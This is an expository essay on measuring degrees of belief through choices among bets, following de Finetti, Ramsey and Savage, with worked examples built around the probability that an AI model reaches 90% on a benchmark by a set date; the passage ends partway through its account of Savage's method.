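# Eliciting Subjective Probabilities for Unprecedented AI Events from Choices among Bets

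## Degrees of belief, bets and events without a base rate

A subjective probability, or degree of belief, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person believes something. A long-standing way to elicit this number is to offer the person bets and see which ones they take. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at this method independently between 1926 and 1928. The American statistician Leonard Savage built it into a full theory of choice in 1954.

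The method is most useful for events with no past frequency to consult. An insurer can look up how many houses burned down last year, but there is no such record for a publicly released AI model scoring at least 90% on a named test before a named date. Call this the threshold event, and suppose that a person, the bettor, believes to degree 0.40 that it will happen. The question is whether bets can reveal that degree of belief, and under what conditions.

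### Why no past frequency settles the matter

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The closest thing to one for the threshold event comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 tests of language models and found 29 of them saturated. That fraction, 0.48, can't simply be used as the event's probability. A test counts as saturated in this paper when the best models score so close together that statistical noise could explain the gap, which can happen at a low score as well as a high one. The count is also not tied to a deadline. And saturation becomes more common with age, and the tests were between 1 and 114 months old, so a new test and a nine-year-old one would need different probabilities.

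A better method would be to count, out of all tests, those on which some model reached 90% within a set time. But we would still have to choose which tests to include. The named test may be a mathematics test, a test written by specialists and a test with fewer than a thousand questions, and the frequency will probably differ between these groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek illustrates it with his own chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname.

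The difficulty is greater for anyone who thinks that a probability is a frequency. On the simplest version of that view, the probability of heads is the number of heads divided by the number of tosses, so a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The threshold event likewise will either happen by the date or not, so its frequency will be 0 or 1, which is no help to someone estimating its probability beforehand.

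Some frequentists answer by imagining the trial repeated without end and taking the limit of the frequencies. De Finetti (1933) gives a good counterexample in *On the Probability Concept*. Suppose infant mortality in a country keeps falling towards zero. The limiting frequency of deaths in the first year is then zero, but an insurance company that set its premiums by that limit would lose money for many years, because its payouts depend on the next few thousand births. The example is relevant to AI test scores, which also have a trend.

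The alternative is to treat a probability as a particular person's degree of belief. Two people with the same evidence may believe the threshold event to degrees 0.40 and 0.15, and the difference alone doesn't mean that either is mistaken. On this view, a person can assign a probability to an unprecedented event just as they would to any other. De Finetti gave the example of budgeting for a new business, where the owner relies on the conditions that seem likely for that business, even if earlier firms faced very different ones. Economists often follow Frank Knight in distinguishing risk, which can be quantified, from uncertainty, which cannot. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a manuscript for the Cambridge Journal of Economics, points out that this distinction disappears once the odds a person would accept are enough to determine a probability for any event.

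### What a bet is worth

Whether someone takes a bet depends on what she believes and what she wants. Decision theorists separate the two by using utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the standard theory, a rational person prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this theory and its rivals.

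An exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why it matters that utility may not be proportional to money. A woman owns £1 and believes to degree 0.50 that it will rain tomorrow. For 40 pence she can buy a bet that pays £1 if it does. She would have £1.60 if it rained and £0.60 if it didn't, an average of £1.10, which is more than she has now. But suppose that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed, so that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. The utility of £1 is 0, that of £1.60 is about 0.47 and that of £0.60 is about −0.51. The expected utility of betting is half of 0.47 minus half of 0.51, or about −0.02. This is less than the 0 she gets from keeping the pound, so she declines the bet.

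She would pay at most about 38 pence. An observer who inferred her belief from her price would put it at 0.38, when it is actually 0.50. If she had a thousand pounds instead of one, she would pay almost exactly 50 pence and the observer would get it right. De Finetti therefore wanted stakes that are small relative to the bettor's wealth. Ramsey objected that people do not bother about trifles. The philosopher Donald Gillies, in his chapter *The subjective theory*, thinks it is usually possible to choose a stake small enough not to hurt but large enough to make the person think. He may well be right for a bet on an AI test, where a hundred dollars would probably be suitable.

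### De Finetti's prices

The betting quotient is the share of the total stakes that a bettor puts up. Someone who bets at 1:4 odds puts up one dollar against another person's four, so her quotient is one fifth, or 0.20. When the total is one dollar, the quotient is the price of the bet. If a bettor pays 0.40 dollars for a bet that returns 1 dollar if the threshold event happens, she gains 0.60 if it does and loses 0.40 if it does not. With a degree of belief of 0.40, her expected gain is 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.40, which is zero. She expects to gain by buying at any lower price or selling at any higher one.

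De Finetti reversed this and used the price to measure the belief. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she is equally willing to buy or sell the bet. In his example, someone who sets the ratio at 0.30 will pay 3, 30 or 300 lire for a promise of 10, 100 or 1,000 lire if the event happens, and is just as willing to take those payments and make those promises herself. Schwarz compares the procedure to weighing, with the observer adjusting the price until the scale balances.

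The bettor must not know in advance which side she will be on. If she knew she would be buying, she would name a low price, and if selling, a high one. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks for the quotient before choosing the size of the stake and who takes which side. The bettor's safest course is then to name the number she believes. De Finetti tried something similar with his students, who had to give quotients for Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else there, nearly always did best. Football has new results every week, which show who is good at naming quotients, but a single threshold event gives no such check.

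### A Dutch book

Selling a bet on the event for 0.40 has the same effect as buying a bet against it for 0.60. Either way, the bettor loses 0.60 if the event happens and gains 0.40 if it does not. So a bettor who prices the bet on the event at 0.40 ought to price the bet against it at 0.60. Suppose she prices the bet against it at 0.70 instead, and someone sells her both.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
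|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event pays | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bet against the event pays | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| She paid for the two | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Her result | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She has paid 1.10 for a certain 1.00. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the person's own prices, that together are sure to lose her money. If she had priced the two bets at 0.40 and 0.50, the other party would have bought both from her for 0.90 and collected 1.00. De Finetti made the same argument for a contest that may end in a win, a draw or a loss. Ratios of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 let an opponent pay 90 lire for a sure 100, and ratios of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40 let the opponent collect 110 lire for paying out 100. The ratios must add up to one to rule out a sure profit for the opponent.

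More generally, de Finetti proved that a set of prices is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability, exactly when no one can make a Dutch book against it. Under those laws, every probability lies between 0 and 1, a certainty has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case add up to 1. Another law governs conditional bets, which the parties call off if a stated condition fails.

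The examples illustrate one half of the theorem. If the prices of all the possible outcomes add up to more than one, an opponent sells the bettor a bet of the same size on each and keeps the excess; if they add up to less, the opponent buys instead. For the other half, suppose the bettor's prices are 0.40 for a bet on the event and 0.60 for a bet against it. The opponent may choose any stakes, S₁ on the event and S₂ against it, where a negative stake means that the two swap sides. If the event happens, the opponent gains 0.40S₁ + 0.60S₂ − S₁ = 0.60(S₂ − S₁). If it does not, the gain is 0.40(S₁ − S₂). Whenever one of these is positive the other is negative, so no choice of stakes guarantees the opponent a gain. Gillies's general proof rests on the same fact, that the opponent's gains, weighted by the bettor's prices, always sum to zero.

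Coherence requires only that the prices a person sets on an event and its complement sum to 1, so 0.99 and 0.01 are as coherent as 0.40 and 0.60. De Finetti compared the laws of probability to those of logic, by which anyone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes must conclude that Socrates is a snake. An incoherent person doesn't necessarily lose anything, either. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that the loss is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets, and that the bettor can refuse or may end up on the winning side. It is better to treat the Dutch book, as Ramsey did, as a symptom of inconsistency. Our careless bettor has put two different prices on the same thing, so what she will accept depends on how someone words the offer.

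### What the step from bets to beliefs assumes

Even if a bettor's prices are coherent, an observer has to make at least five assumptions about the bettor and the bet before treating those prices as beliefs.

Of any two options, she must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and her preferences must not be circular. De Finetti's method also requires her to have a single price for each bet, which many people don't have. They might buy a bet on the threshold event at 0.30, sell it at 0.50, and do neither at prices in between. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, remarked that almost everyone in the field feels some unease when asked for one more decimal place, and he proposed a theory with an upper and a lower probability instead of a single number. De Finetti granted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he argued that all applied mathematics needs this fiction. That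 defense seems fair for the second decimal place, but it is harder to accept for a gap as wide as 0.30 to 0.50.

The value of the prize must not depend on the event. Suppose the bettor expects to lose her job if an AI model passes the test, and a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her. She will pay up to 57 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the model passes, even though her degree of belief that it will pass is only 0.40, because the bet also insures her against losing her job. Personal liking can also distort the price. *The Concept of Subjective Probability*, from the History of Economic Thought Website, gives the example of someone who backs a horse because she likes its name.

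A person's prices for bets reveal her degrees of belief only if she treats known and unknown chances alike. She may pay 0.40 for a prize that depends on drawing one of 40 red balls from an urn of 100, but offer only 0.35 when the prize depends on an AI test, because she dislikes unknown chances. If the same dislike leads her to offer 0.50 for the bet against, her two prices for the AI test add up to 0.85 rather than 1, and an observer who takes both as degrees of belief will call her incoherent.

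Both parties to a bet must have the same event in mind. "Scores at least 90%" leaves open which version of the test counts, who runs it, how many attempts the model gets and whether it may use tools. Such gaps are common enough that Akhtar and colleagues had to leave out tests with ambiguous scoring or unclear procedures. If an event is loosely worded, a price of 0.40 may reflect a guess about how the bet will be settled as much as a belief about AI.

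Finally, the winner must be able to collect. If the bettor thinks there is a one in ten chance that the other side will fail to pay, whatever the result, the bet is worth $0.36 to her instead of $0.40, even though her probability for the test result has not changed.

Even with all five in place, a bet can disturb what it measures. Schwarz is confident that he will buy no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay for a bet that he will buy none, because buying it would make it lose. He rejects the betting price as a definition of belief because of cases like this and because of the gap between money and utility. Gillies makes the weaker and more defensible claim that the betting price is a reasonable way to measure belief in many situations. De Finetti had given up on bets by 1981 because he had come to think that they belong to the theory of games, where each side tries to outguess the other.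 He preferred scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating her honest probability. Ramsey had kept bets but used stakes other than money.

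## Ramsey's proposal of 1926, applied to an AI benchmark

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, the year after his death. He thought betting was a sound way to measure belief, but an inexact one when the stakes are money, partly because the value of money to a person isn't proportional to the amount. Some people also enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion of the thing she is betting on.

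A money bet can give a badly wrong estimate of someone's degree of belief in the threshold event. Suppose the utility of money to our bettor is the square root of the number of dollars, so that $100 is worth 10 units to her and $16 is worth 4. She believes to degree 0.40 that the event will happen, so a ticket that pays $100 if it does has an expected utility of 0.40 × 10, or 4. She is therefore indifferent between the ticket and $16 for certain. An observer who divided 16 by 100 would put her degree of belief at 0.16.

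Ramsey showed how to derive 0.40 from the same indifference. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which he considered a useful approximation for deliberate choices, though not true of everything people do. But the observer starts out knowing neither the person's beliefs nor her utilities. Ramsey therefore began with one event whose probability the observer can establish before knowing any utilities. The observer uses that event to measure her utilities, then uses those to measure all her other beliefs. Ramsey explained these steps only briefly, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) and *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott, 2017) reconstruct them.

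### Finding one half

The observer picks two prizes that the bettor values differently, say $100 and nothing, and offers her a choice. Either she gets $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the prizes trade places and she gets $100 on tails. If she thought heads more likely, she would want the $100 on heads. If she doesn't care, and h is her degree of belief in heads, then

h·u(100) + (1 − h)·u(0) = h·u(0) + (1 − h)·u(100).

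Since u(100) and u(0) differ, this can hold only if h is 0.50. The observer doesn't need to know what either prize is worth to her, or how the coin has landed in the past. Even a coin that landed heads in seven of its last ten tosses can be used, as long as she doesn't mind which side wins the prize.

She must also not care how the coin lands for its own sake. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if its truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the person values any outcome. Elliott gives the example of a choice between a puppy and a kitten. The proposition that puppies spread disease and kittens do not would be a bad substitute for the coin, because its truth would change how desirable the puppy is.

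### A scale of value

With the coin, the observer can compare differences in utility. Suppose the bettor is indifferent between two gambles, one giving A on heads and D on tails, the other giving B on heads and C on tails. Heads and tails have equal weight, so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), or u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Getting A instead of B is therefore worth as much to her as getting C instead of D.

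Let A be $100, B and C both be $25, and D be nothing. The first gamble is then a coin toss for $100, and the second is $25 whatever happens. Our bettor is indifferent, because a half chance of 10 units is worth the same as a certain 5. So $25 lies halfway in value between nothing and $100, although it is only a quarter of the money. The observer can set the value of nothing at 0 and the value of $100 at 1, much as Celsius assigned numbers to freezing and boiling water, which puts $25 at 0.50.

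Bradley describes the rest of the scale as repeated halving. A coin toss for $25 is worth $6.25 to her, so $6.25 gets 0.25. The amount halfway in value between $6.25 and $25 is about $14.06, at 0.375, and the amount halfway in value between $14.06 and $25 is about $19.14, at 0.4375. After seven midpoints, each chosen to close in on $16, the observer knows that the value of $16 lies between 0.398 and 0.406.

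### Sixteen dollars for certain

Only now does the threshold event come in. If A for certain is exactly as good to the bettor as B if the event happens and C if it does not, then u(A) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(C), and her degree of belief is

p = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

For $16, $100 and nothing, this is (0.40 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.40. Her original units give (4 − 0) / (10 − 0), which is also 0.40, because changing the zero or the unit of the scale doesn't affect a ratio of differences.

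Other prizes ought to give the same answer. If the ticket paid $100 when the event happened and $4 when it didn't, she should find it as good as about $27. If she said $20 instead, the formula would give 0.31, and no single number would be her degree of belief. Ramsey's axioms do not rule this out. He separately assumed that the answer is the same whatever the prizes, and Elliott does too.

No step in this procedure uses a base rate, so the formula works the same way for a first-ever event as for a house fire. The observer infers from the bettor's indifference to a swap that the bettor considers the coin fair, then uses bets on the coin to measure how much the bettor values the dollars. The AI model's score matters only in the last comparison.

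An AI event can still make the method less accurate by changing what the prizes are worth. Ramsey noted that the event whose probability he is measuring need not be ethically neutral, provided that B includes its happening and C includes its not happening. Strictly, then, B is $100 in a world where a released model has reached 90%, and C is $0 in a world where none has. But the observer built the dollar scale from coin tosses unrelated to AI. If the event would change the value of money, as explosive economic growth might, that scale would misvalue the prizes. For a single test score, the error is probably small for most people.

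To remove it, the observer would have to offer coin tosses for prizes that include the test result, and no experimenter can bring about a test result. Ramsey imagined someone with "the power of the Almighty" who could award whole courses of the world as prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who came to believe in such a power would no longer have the beliefs the observer wanted to measure. Our bettor, for example, would expect the experimenter to rig the test. Elliott reports that Bradley suggests asking her to choose as if the options were really available. That avoids the problem but leaves her with nothing at stake.

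A bet on the threshold event can affect its own result, as Schwarz's bet on buying no bets can. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (Eriksson and Rabinowicz, 2013) points out that a person's belief in an event can differ from her belief that the event would happen if she bet on it. Suppose the bettor works at an AI company and could persuade her colleagues to prepare a model for the named test. She wouldn't bother for $100 but might for $1 million, so her price for the larger bet would partly reflect her own plans. Small stakes are therefore safer, as they were for de Finetti.

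### The axioms

Ramsey listed eight conditions that a person's preferences have to meet for the scale of value to exist. In words, they are:

1. At least one ethically neutral proposition has a probability of one half.
2. Any other such proposition gives the same comparisons, and equal differences run in the same direction: if A is better than B, then C is better than D.
3. If A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C.
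4. If one difference in value equals a second, and the second equals a third, then the first equals the third.
5. Given any three values, exactly one further value completes an equal difference.
6. Exactly one value lies midway between any two.
7. Any progression of values has a limit.
8. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

Elliott finds the seventh mysterious, and his best guess is that it guarantees an outcome exactly as good as each gamble. The method needs such an outcome, here the $16, to put in the formula. The sixth requires infinitely many outcomes. Amounts in whole cents soon aren't enough, because the amount halfway in value between nothing and $6.25 is $1.5625.

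The third and fourth conditions seem to be requirements of consistency. The first, fifth and sixth instead require certain propositions and outcomes to exist, and nobody is irrational for lacking an exact midpoint. This difference matters because Ramsey wanted to show that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief. He didn't write out a full proof, which he said would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

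### Conditional belief

Ramsey also measured how strongly a person believes one thing given another. Suppose only a new model could reach 90%. The bettor compares a ticket that pays $100 if a new model comes out and reaches 90% with a ticket that pays $36 if a new model comes out, whatever it scores. Both pay nothing if no new model comes out. The $36 is worth 6 units to her and the $100 is worth 10. If she is indifferent between the tickets, her degree of belief in a score of 90%, given a release, is 6/10, or 0.60.

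Suppose she believes in the release to degree two thirds. The $36 ticket is then worth two thirds of 6 units, or 4, which is the value of $16. The $100 ticket is also worth 4 units, and $100 itself is worth 10, so she believes to degree 0.40 that a new model will come out and reach 90%. That is two thirds times 0.60, as the multiplication law of probability requires. Ramsey derived the other laws from preferences in a similar way. He warned that she would not necessarily believe to degree 0.60 that the model will reach 90% after hearing of a release, because the news might change her other beliefs as well.

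Ramsey's proof that probabilities add up needs the further assumption that, for any given value, there is a world of that value in which the event happens and another in which it doesn't. Bradley shows that this assumption contradicts the rest of Ramsey's framework. He replaces it with what he calls conditionalism, the principle that however good or bad a possibility is on average, some imaginable circumstances would make it exactly as good as any other. The principle seems reasonable for an AI model reaching 90%, since someone who dreads that event can presumably imagine large enough compensations.

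### A version with a finite number of choices

Nobody can make the infinitely many comparisons that Ramsey's axioms describe. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) gives a version of the axioms for a finite list of outcomes equally spaced in utility. For our bettor, the list could be $0, $4, $16, $36, $64 and $100, which are worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of utility.

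They also never ask a person to choose between a gamble and a sure thing. Someone who likes or dislikes gambling as such will misprice the $100 ticket against $16 in hand, but the distortion cancels out if both options are gambles. For example, the first gamble could pay $100 if the threshold event happens and $4 if not, and the second $16 if it happens and $36 if not. At a degree of belief of 0.40, both have an expected utility of 5.2, so the bettor is indifferent. Compared with the second gamble, the first would give her 6 more units of utility if the event happened and 4 fewer if it didn't. From her indifference, the observer calculates her degree of belief as 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.40.

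The method limits precision. With N outcomes, it can produce only probabilities of the form m / (m + n), where m and n are whole numbers below N. Six outcomes allow 2/5 and 3/7 but nothing in between, so a bettor who believed the event to degree 0.41 would violate the axioms. Davidson and Suppes show that some available fraction always lies within 1/(N + 1) of any given probability, so 99 outcomes would be enough to come within 0.01. The probabilities also don't always add up. Six outcomes can represent two mutually exclusive events with probabilities of 2/5 and 1/6, but not the event that one or the other happens, which would need 17/30. These limitations seem acceptable for a rough estimate of the probability of one AI event.

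### Whether anything is ethically neutral

Ramsey's definition of ethical neutrality relied on logical atomism, Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory that the world consists of simple facts, any of which could be different while the others stayed the same. Few philosophers now accept this theory. Howard Sobel objected that even if it were true, almost nothing would be neutral. For example, Sobel does not care whether former US vice president Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head, but in some possible worlds Sobel has bet money on it. Elliott replies that Ramsey compared worlds that are alike in every other respect, including what each bet pays.

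Without atomism, a natural definition is that a coin toss is neutral if every proposition compatible with both results is equally good to the person whichever way the coin lands. Elliott reports a counterexample, the proposition that either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get a kick in the shins. It is compatible with both results but better for me if the coin lands heads. A similar proposition exists for any event, so nothing is neutral in this sense. Bradley had noticed that a coin toss always matters to conditional prospects such as "a holiday if heads", and he limited the definition to ordinary propositions. Elliott's counterexample is an ordinary proposition, so this restriction doesn't exclude it.

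Elliott's own solution uses different prizes of equal value. Take two worlds that the bettor likes equally, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, and two worse worlds that she also likes equally, again one with heads and one with tails. She then chooses between two bets. The first gives her the good world on heads and the bad one on tails, and the second gives her the bad world on heads and the good one on tails. If she is indifferent, she believes in heads to degree one half, by the same algebra as before, even if she cares a great deal about how the coin lands in other worlds. Elliott needs only enough pairs of equally good worlds, such as two that differ in how an unseen coin landed far away.

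His axioms give each event a number from 0 to 1, but the numbers don't have to satisfy the laws of probability. A bettor could satisfy every axiom and still be more confident that a model will score at least 95% than that it will score at least 90%. Elliott adds one condition to exclude this and another to make the numbers for an event and its complement sum to 1.

The problem is mostly theoretical when the prizes are in dollars, because the coin has to be neutral only with respect to those prizes, and hardly anyone cares whether she wins $25 on heads or on tails. The problem is much more serious for anyone who defines degrees of belief by Ramsey's procedure, since a person for whom nothing was neutral would then have no degrees of belief.

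### People who weigh risk

Ramsey's formula can also give the wrong probability for people who do not maximize expected utility. Many prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a good chance of the same million, a smaller chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. When neither option is certain, the same people often choose the one that could pay five million. Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices for which no assignment of utilities to money can explain this pattern.

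The philosopher Lara Buchak accounts for it with risk-weighted expected utility. Her theory adds a function r, which converts the probability of the better prize into the weight that the person gives it. If a gamble pays B with probability p and a worse prize C otherwise, its value is

u(C) + r(p)·(u(B) − u(C)).

The function r rises continuously from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility, and for a cautious person r(p) is lower than p. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both value money in proportion to the number of dollars and both think that a coin is fair. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and Bob will pay only up to 10 cents. Ramsey's formula therefore puts Bob's degree of belief in heads at 0.10, although it is actually 0.5.

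Bettors with quite different degrees of belief can therefore be indifferent between $16 and the $100 ticket. Here p² is an example of a cautious r(p).

| Utility of money | r(p) | Degree of belief in the threshold event |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to dollars | p | 0.16 |
| Square root of dollars | p | 0.40 |
| Proportional to dollars | p² | 0.40 |
| Square root of dollars | p² | 0.63 |

Neth corrects Ramsey's formula by undoing the weighting:

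p = r⁻¹[(u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))].

In the third row of the table, the fraction in brackets is 0.16, so p is its square root, 0.40.

The observer still has to find r. Ramsey's swap test still works, because r always gives a more probable event a greater weight, so a person who doesn't mind which side of the coin wins the prize must find the two sides equally likely. Neth extends the test to lotteries. If the bettor doesn't care which of 100 tickets wins the prize, any 40 of them have a probability of 0.40 for her. If the person in the third row is indifferent between $16 and a bet that pays $100 if one of those 40 tickets is drawn, then r(0.40) is 0.16. The observer could also have the bettor choose directly between a bet on the tickets and a bet on the AI event, which comes close to Savage's proposal.

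The method assumes that the observer already knows the bettor's utilities, but coin tosses alone can mislead the observer about them. Someone who values money in proportion to dollars and has r(p) = p² will take $25 for a coin toss between $100 and nothing, as our square-root bettor does. A toss between $100 and $25 distinguishes them, because our bettor values it at $56.25 and the other person values it at $43.75. Neth notes that a condition of Buchak's allows utilities to be measured for such people in general. Measuring all of r would take infinitely many lotteries, but measuring a single belief requires only the part of r near that belief.

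### Whether preferences reveal belief at all

Ramsey wrote that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. Elliott sees in this some sympathy for operationalism, the doctrine that a quantity is only the result of a measuring procedure. Bradley says that Ramsey was not an operationalist, because he knew that measuring belief requires a theory of what belief does. Ramsey rejected feelings as a measure of belief because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted.

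Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that a person can have beliefs without preferring any outcome to another. They imagined a Zen monk who doesn't care whether he gets the $100 ticket, $16 or nothing. He may still think that the threshold event has a probability of 0.40, but none of his choices could reveal this.

Lyle Zynda raised a different problem in 2000. Each degree of belief p can be replaced with 9p + 1, so that the scale runs from 1 to 10 and 0.40 becomes 4.6. If the rule for choosing now subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighting the utilities, the bettor makes the same choices. But her beliefs in the event and its complement are now 4.6 and 6.4, which add up to 11 instead of 1. Choices alone therefore can't show that her beliefs obey the laws of probability. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg added in 2011 that real people's preferences break the axioms, so a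 definition of belief that depends on those axioms would not apply to them.

Elliott defends the link between belief and preference in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), and he also suggests a functionalist reading of Ramsey, on which a belief is a state that combines with desires to cause actions. A functionalist can answer that the monk's belief would guide his choices if he wanted anything. Zynda's two scales are a little like Celsius and Fahrenheit. They undermine the attempt to derive the laws of probability from choices, but an observer can still use the ordinary scale for everyone and compare the results. Real people are inconsistent, but Ramsey compared his assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although physicists know it is false. These replies are convincing if preferences are only evidence of belief, which is all an observer needs to ask about an AI test.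 They are weaker as a defense of the claim that preferences define belief.

In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped interpreting subjective probability psychologically, as he had in 1926, and instead treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

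## Savage's proposal of 1954, applied to the same event

Ramsey measured a person's values first and used them to work out her beliefs. Savage instead asked which of two events she would rather bet on, turned her answers into probabilities, and then measured utility. He also wrote out the proof, which Ramsey had not done. He published the theory in 1954 and made small corrections for the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972).

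### States, outcomes and acts

In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the decision, and an event is a set of states. An outcome, which he called a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns one outcome to each state.

Savage's example is a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet either way, but wastes an egg if it was good.

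Bets are acts too. For the threshold event, the shortest list has two states.

| Act | A model reaches 90% by the date | No model does |
|---|---|---|
| Take a ticket on the event | $100 | $0 |
| Take a ticket against it | $0 | $100 |
| Take $16 | $16 | $16 |

The last of these is a constant act, because it has the same outcome in every state.

### The seven postulates

Savage's postulates are conditions on a person's preferences among acts.

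| | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. | If she likes a ticket on a mathematics test at least as much as one on a coding test, and that one at least as much as one on a law test, she likes the first at least as much as the third. |
| P2 | If two acts have the same outcome outside some event, her choice between them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is. | If she would rather bet on an American company than a Chinese one to reach 90% first, she still would if both tickets also paid out when nobody reached it. |
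| P3 | Learning that a possible event has happened doesn't change which of two outcomes she prefers. | She prefers $100 to nothing whether or not a model reaches 90%. |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. | If she would rather bet on the threshold event than on three heads in a row for $100, she also would for $10. |
| P5 | She prefers some outcome to some other. | She prefers $100 to nothing. |
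| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states into events so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them leaves her preference the same. | If she prefers the ticket on the threshold event to one on three heads, she still does if her ticket becomes worthless should 30 other coin tosses all land heads. |
| P7 | If she likes every possible outcome of one act at least as much as a second act, she likes the first act at least as much as the second, and the same holds with "at most". | If she likes every sum that a ticket linked to the model's score could pay at least as much as the ticket on the threshold event, she likes the score-linked ticket at least as much. |

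P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republican or the Democrat won the next election, and who therefore buys it without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that this example illustrates a simpler idea, dominance, because the businessman is comparing two acts and P2 is about four. They instead use a race between three horses, in which someone choosing between a bet on horse A and a bet on horse B can ignore horse C, as long as both bets pay the same if C wins. Many people nevertheless violate P2 when they know some of the chances and not others.

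Savage used the postulates to check his own decisions, much as he would use logic to check his beliefs. He didn't claim that people always obey them. When he noticed that he preferred act A to act B, B to C, and C to A, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself. After he reflected, at least one of these preferences always disappeared.

Suppes objected that P5 and P6 are not conditions of rationality, because they require certain things to exist, as some of Ramsey's axioms do. A patient deciding whether to have major surgery doesn't think about long sequences of coin tosses, and Suppes doubted that doing so would help. This is a good objection to P6 as a rule of reason, but it matters less to someone measuring a belief about an AI test, who can supply the coin tosses as part of the measurement.

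### Ranking events by likelihood

Savage imagined a man holding a brown egg and a white egg. The man picks one, and we pay him a dollar if it is good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that he has no other interest in their condition. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. Nobody can offer our bettor a similar exchange for the threshold event.

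The corresponding question for her is, "Would you rather have $100 if a model reaches 90%, or $100 if this coin lands heads?" Her degree of belief that a model will reach 90% is 0.40, so she chooses the coin. By asking her about many pairs of events, an observer can rank the events by how likely she thinks they are.

P1 to P5 guarantee that the ranking behaves as a ranking by probability should. It is complete and transitive, and no event is less likely than an impossible one. Adding the same event to both sides doesn't change the order, provided that event can't occur together with either of the others. If she thinks an American company is more likely to be first than a Chinese one, she must also think "American or European" more likely than "Chinese or European". She also can't be more confident of a score of at least 95% than of a score of at least 90%, because a ticket on at least 90%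 pays whenever a ticket on at least 95% does. Elliott's basic axioms didn't rule this out.

The ranking must also be the same for every prize, but with some prizes it would change. Suppose the prize is a year's subscription to the best available AI model, which is worth 10 units of utility to our bettor if a model has reached 90% and 5 units if none has. A ticket that pays the subscription on the threshold event is worth 0.40 × 10, or 4 units. A ticket that pays it on heads is worth half her average valuation of 7 units, or 3.5. She would therefore bet on the threshold event to win a subscription but on heads to win cash. An observer who saw only these two choices couldn't tell which event she thought more likely.

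Like Ramsey, Savage conceded that people may not think carefully about a very small prize. He dealt with this by assuming that thinking takes no effort.

### Counting coin sequences

To turn the ranking into a number, the observer can compare the threshold event with a series of coin tosses. Three tosses have eight possible sequences. If our bettor doesn't care which of them wins a prize, she considers all eight equally likely. She would rather have $100 if a model reaches 90% than $100 if any of three named sequences comes up, but she prefers the coins when four sequences are named. Her degree of belief that a model will reach 90% is therefore between 3/8 (0.375) and 4/8 (0.50).

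Five tosses have 32 sequences, and five questions are enough to find the right place among them.

| Winning sequences out of 32 | Chance | She prefers to bet on |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.500 | the coins |
| 8 | 0.250 | the AI model |
| 12 | 0.375 | the AI model |
| 14 | 0.438 | the coins |
| 13 | 0.406 | the coins |

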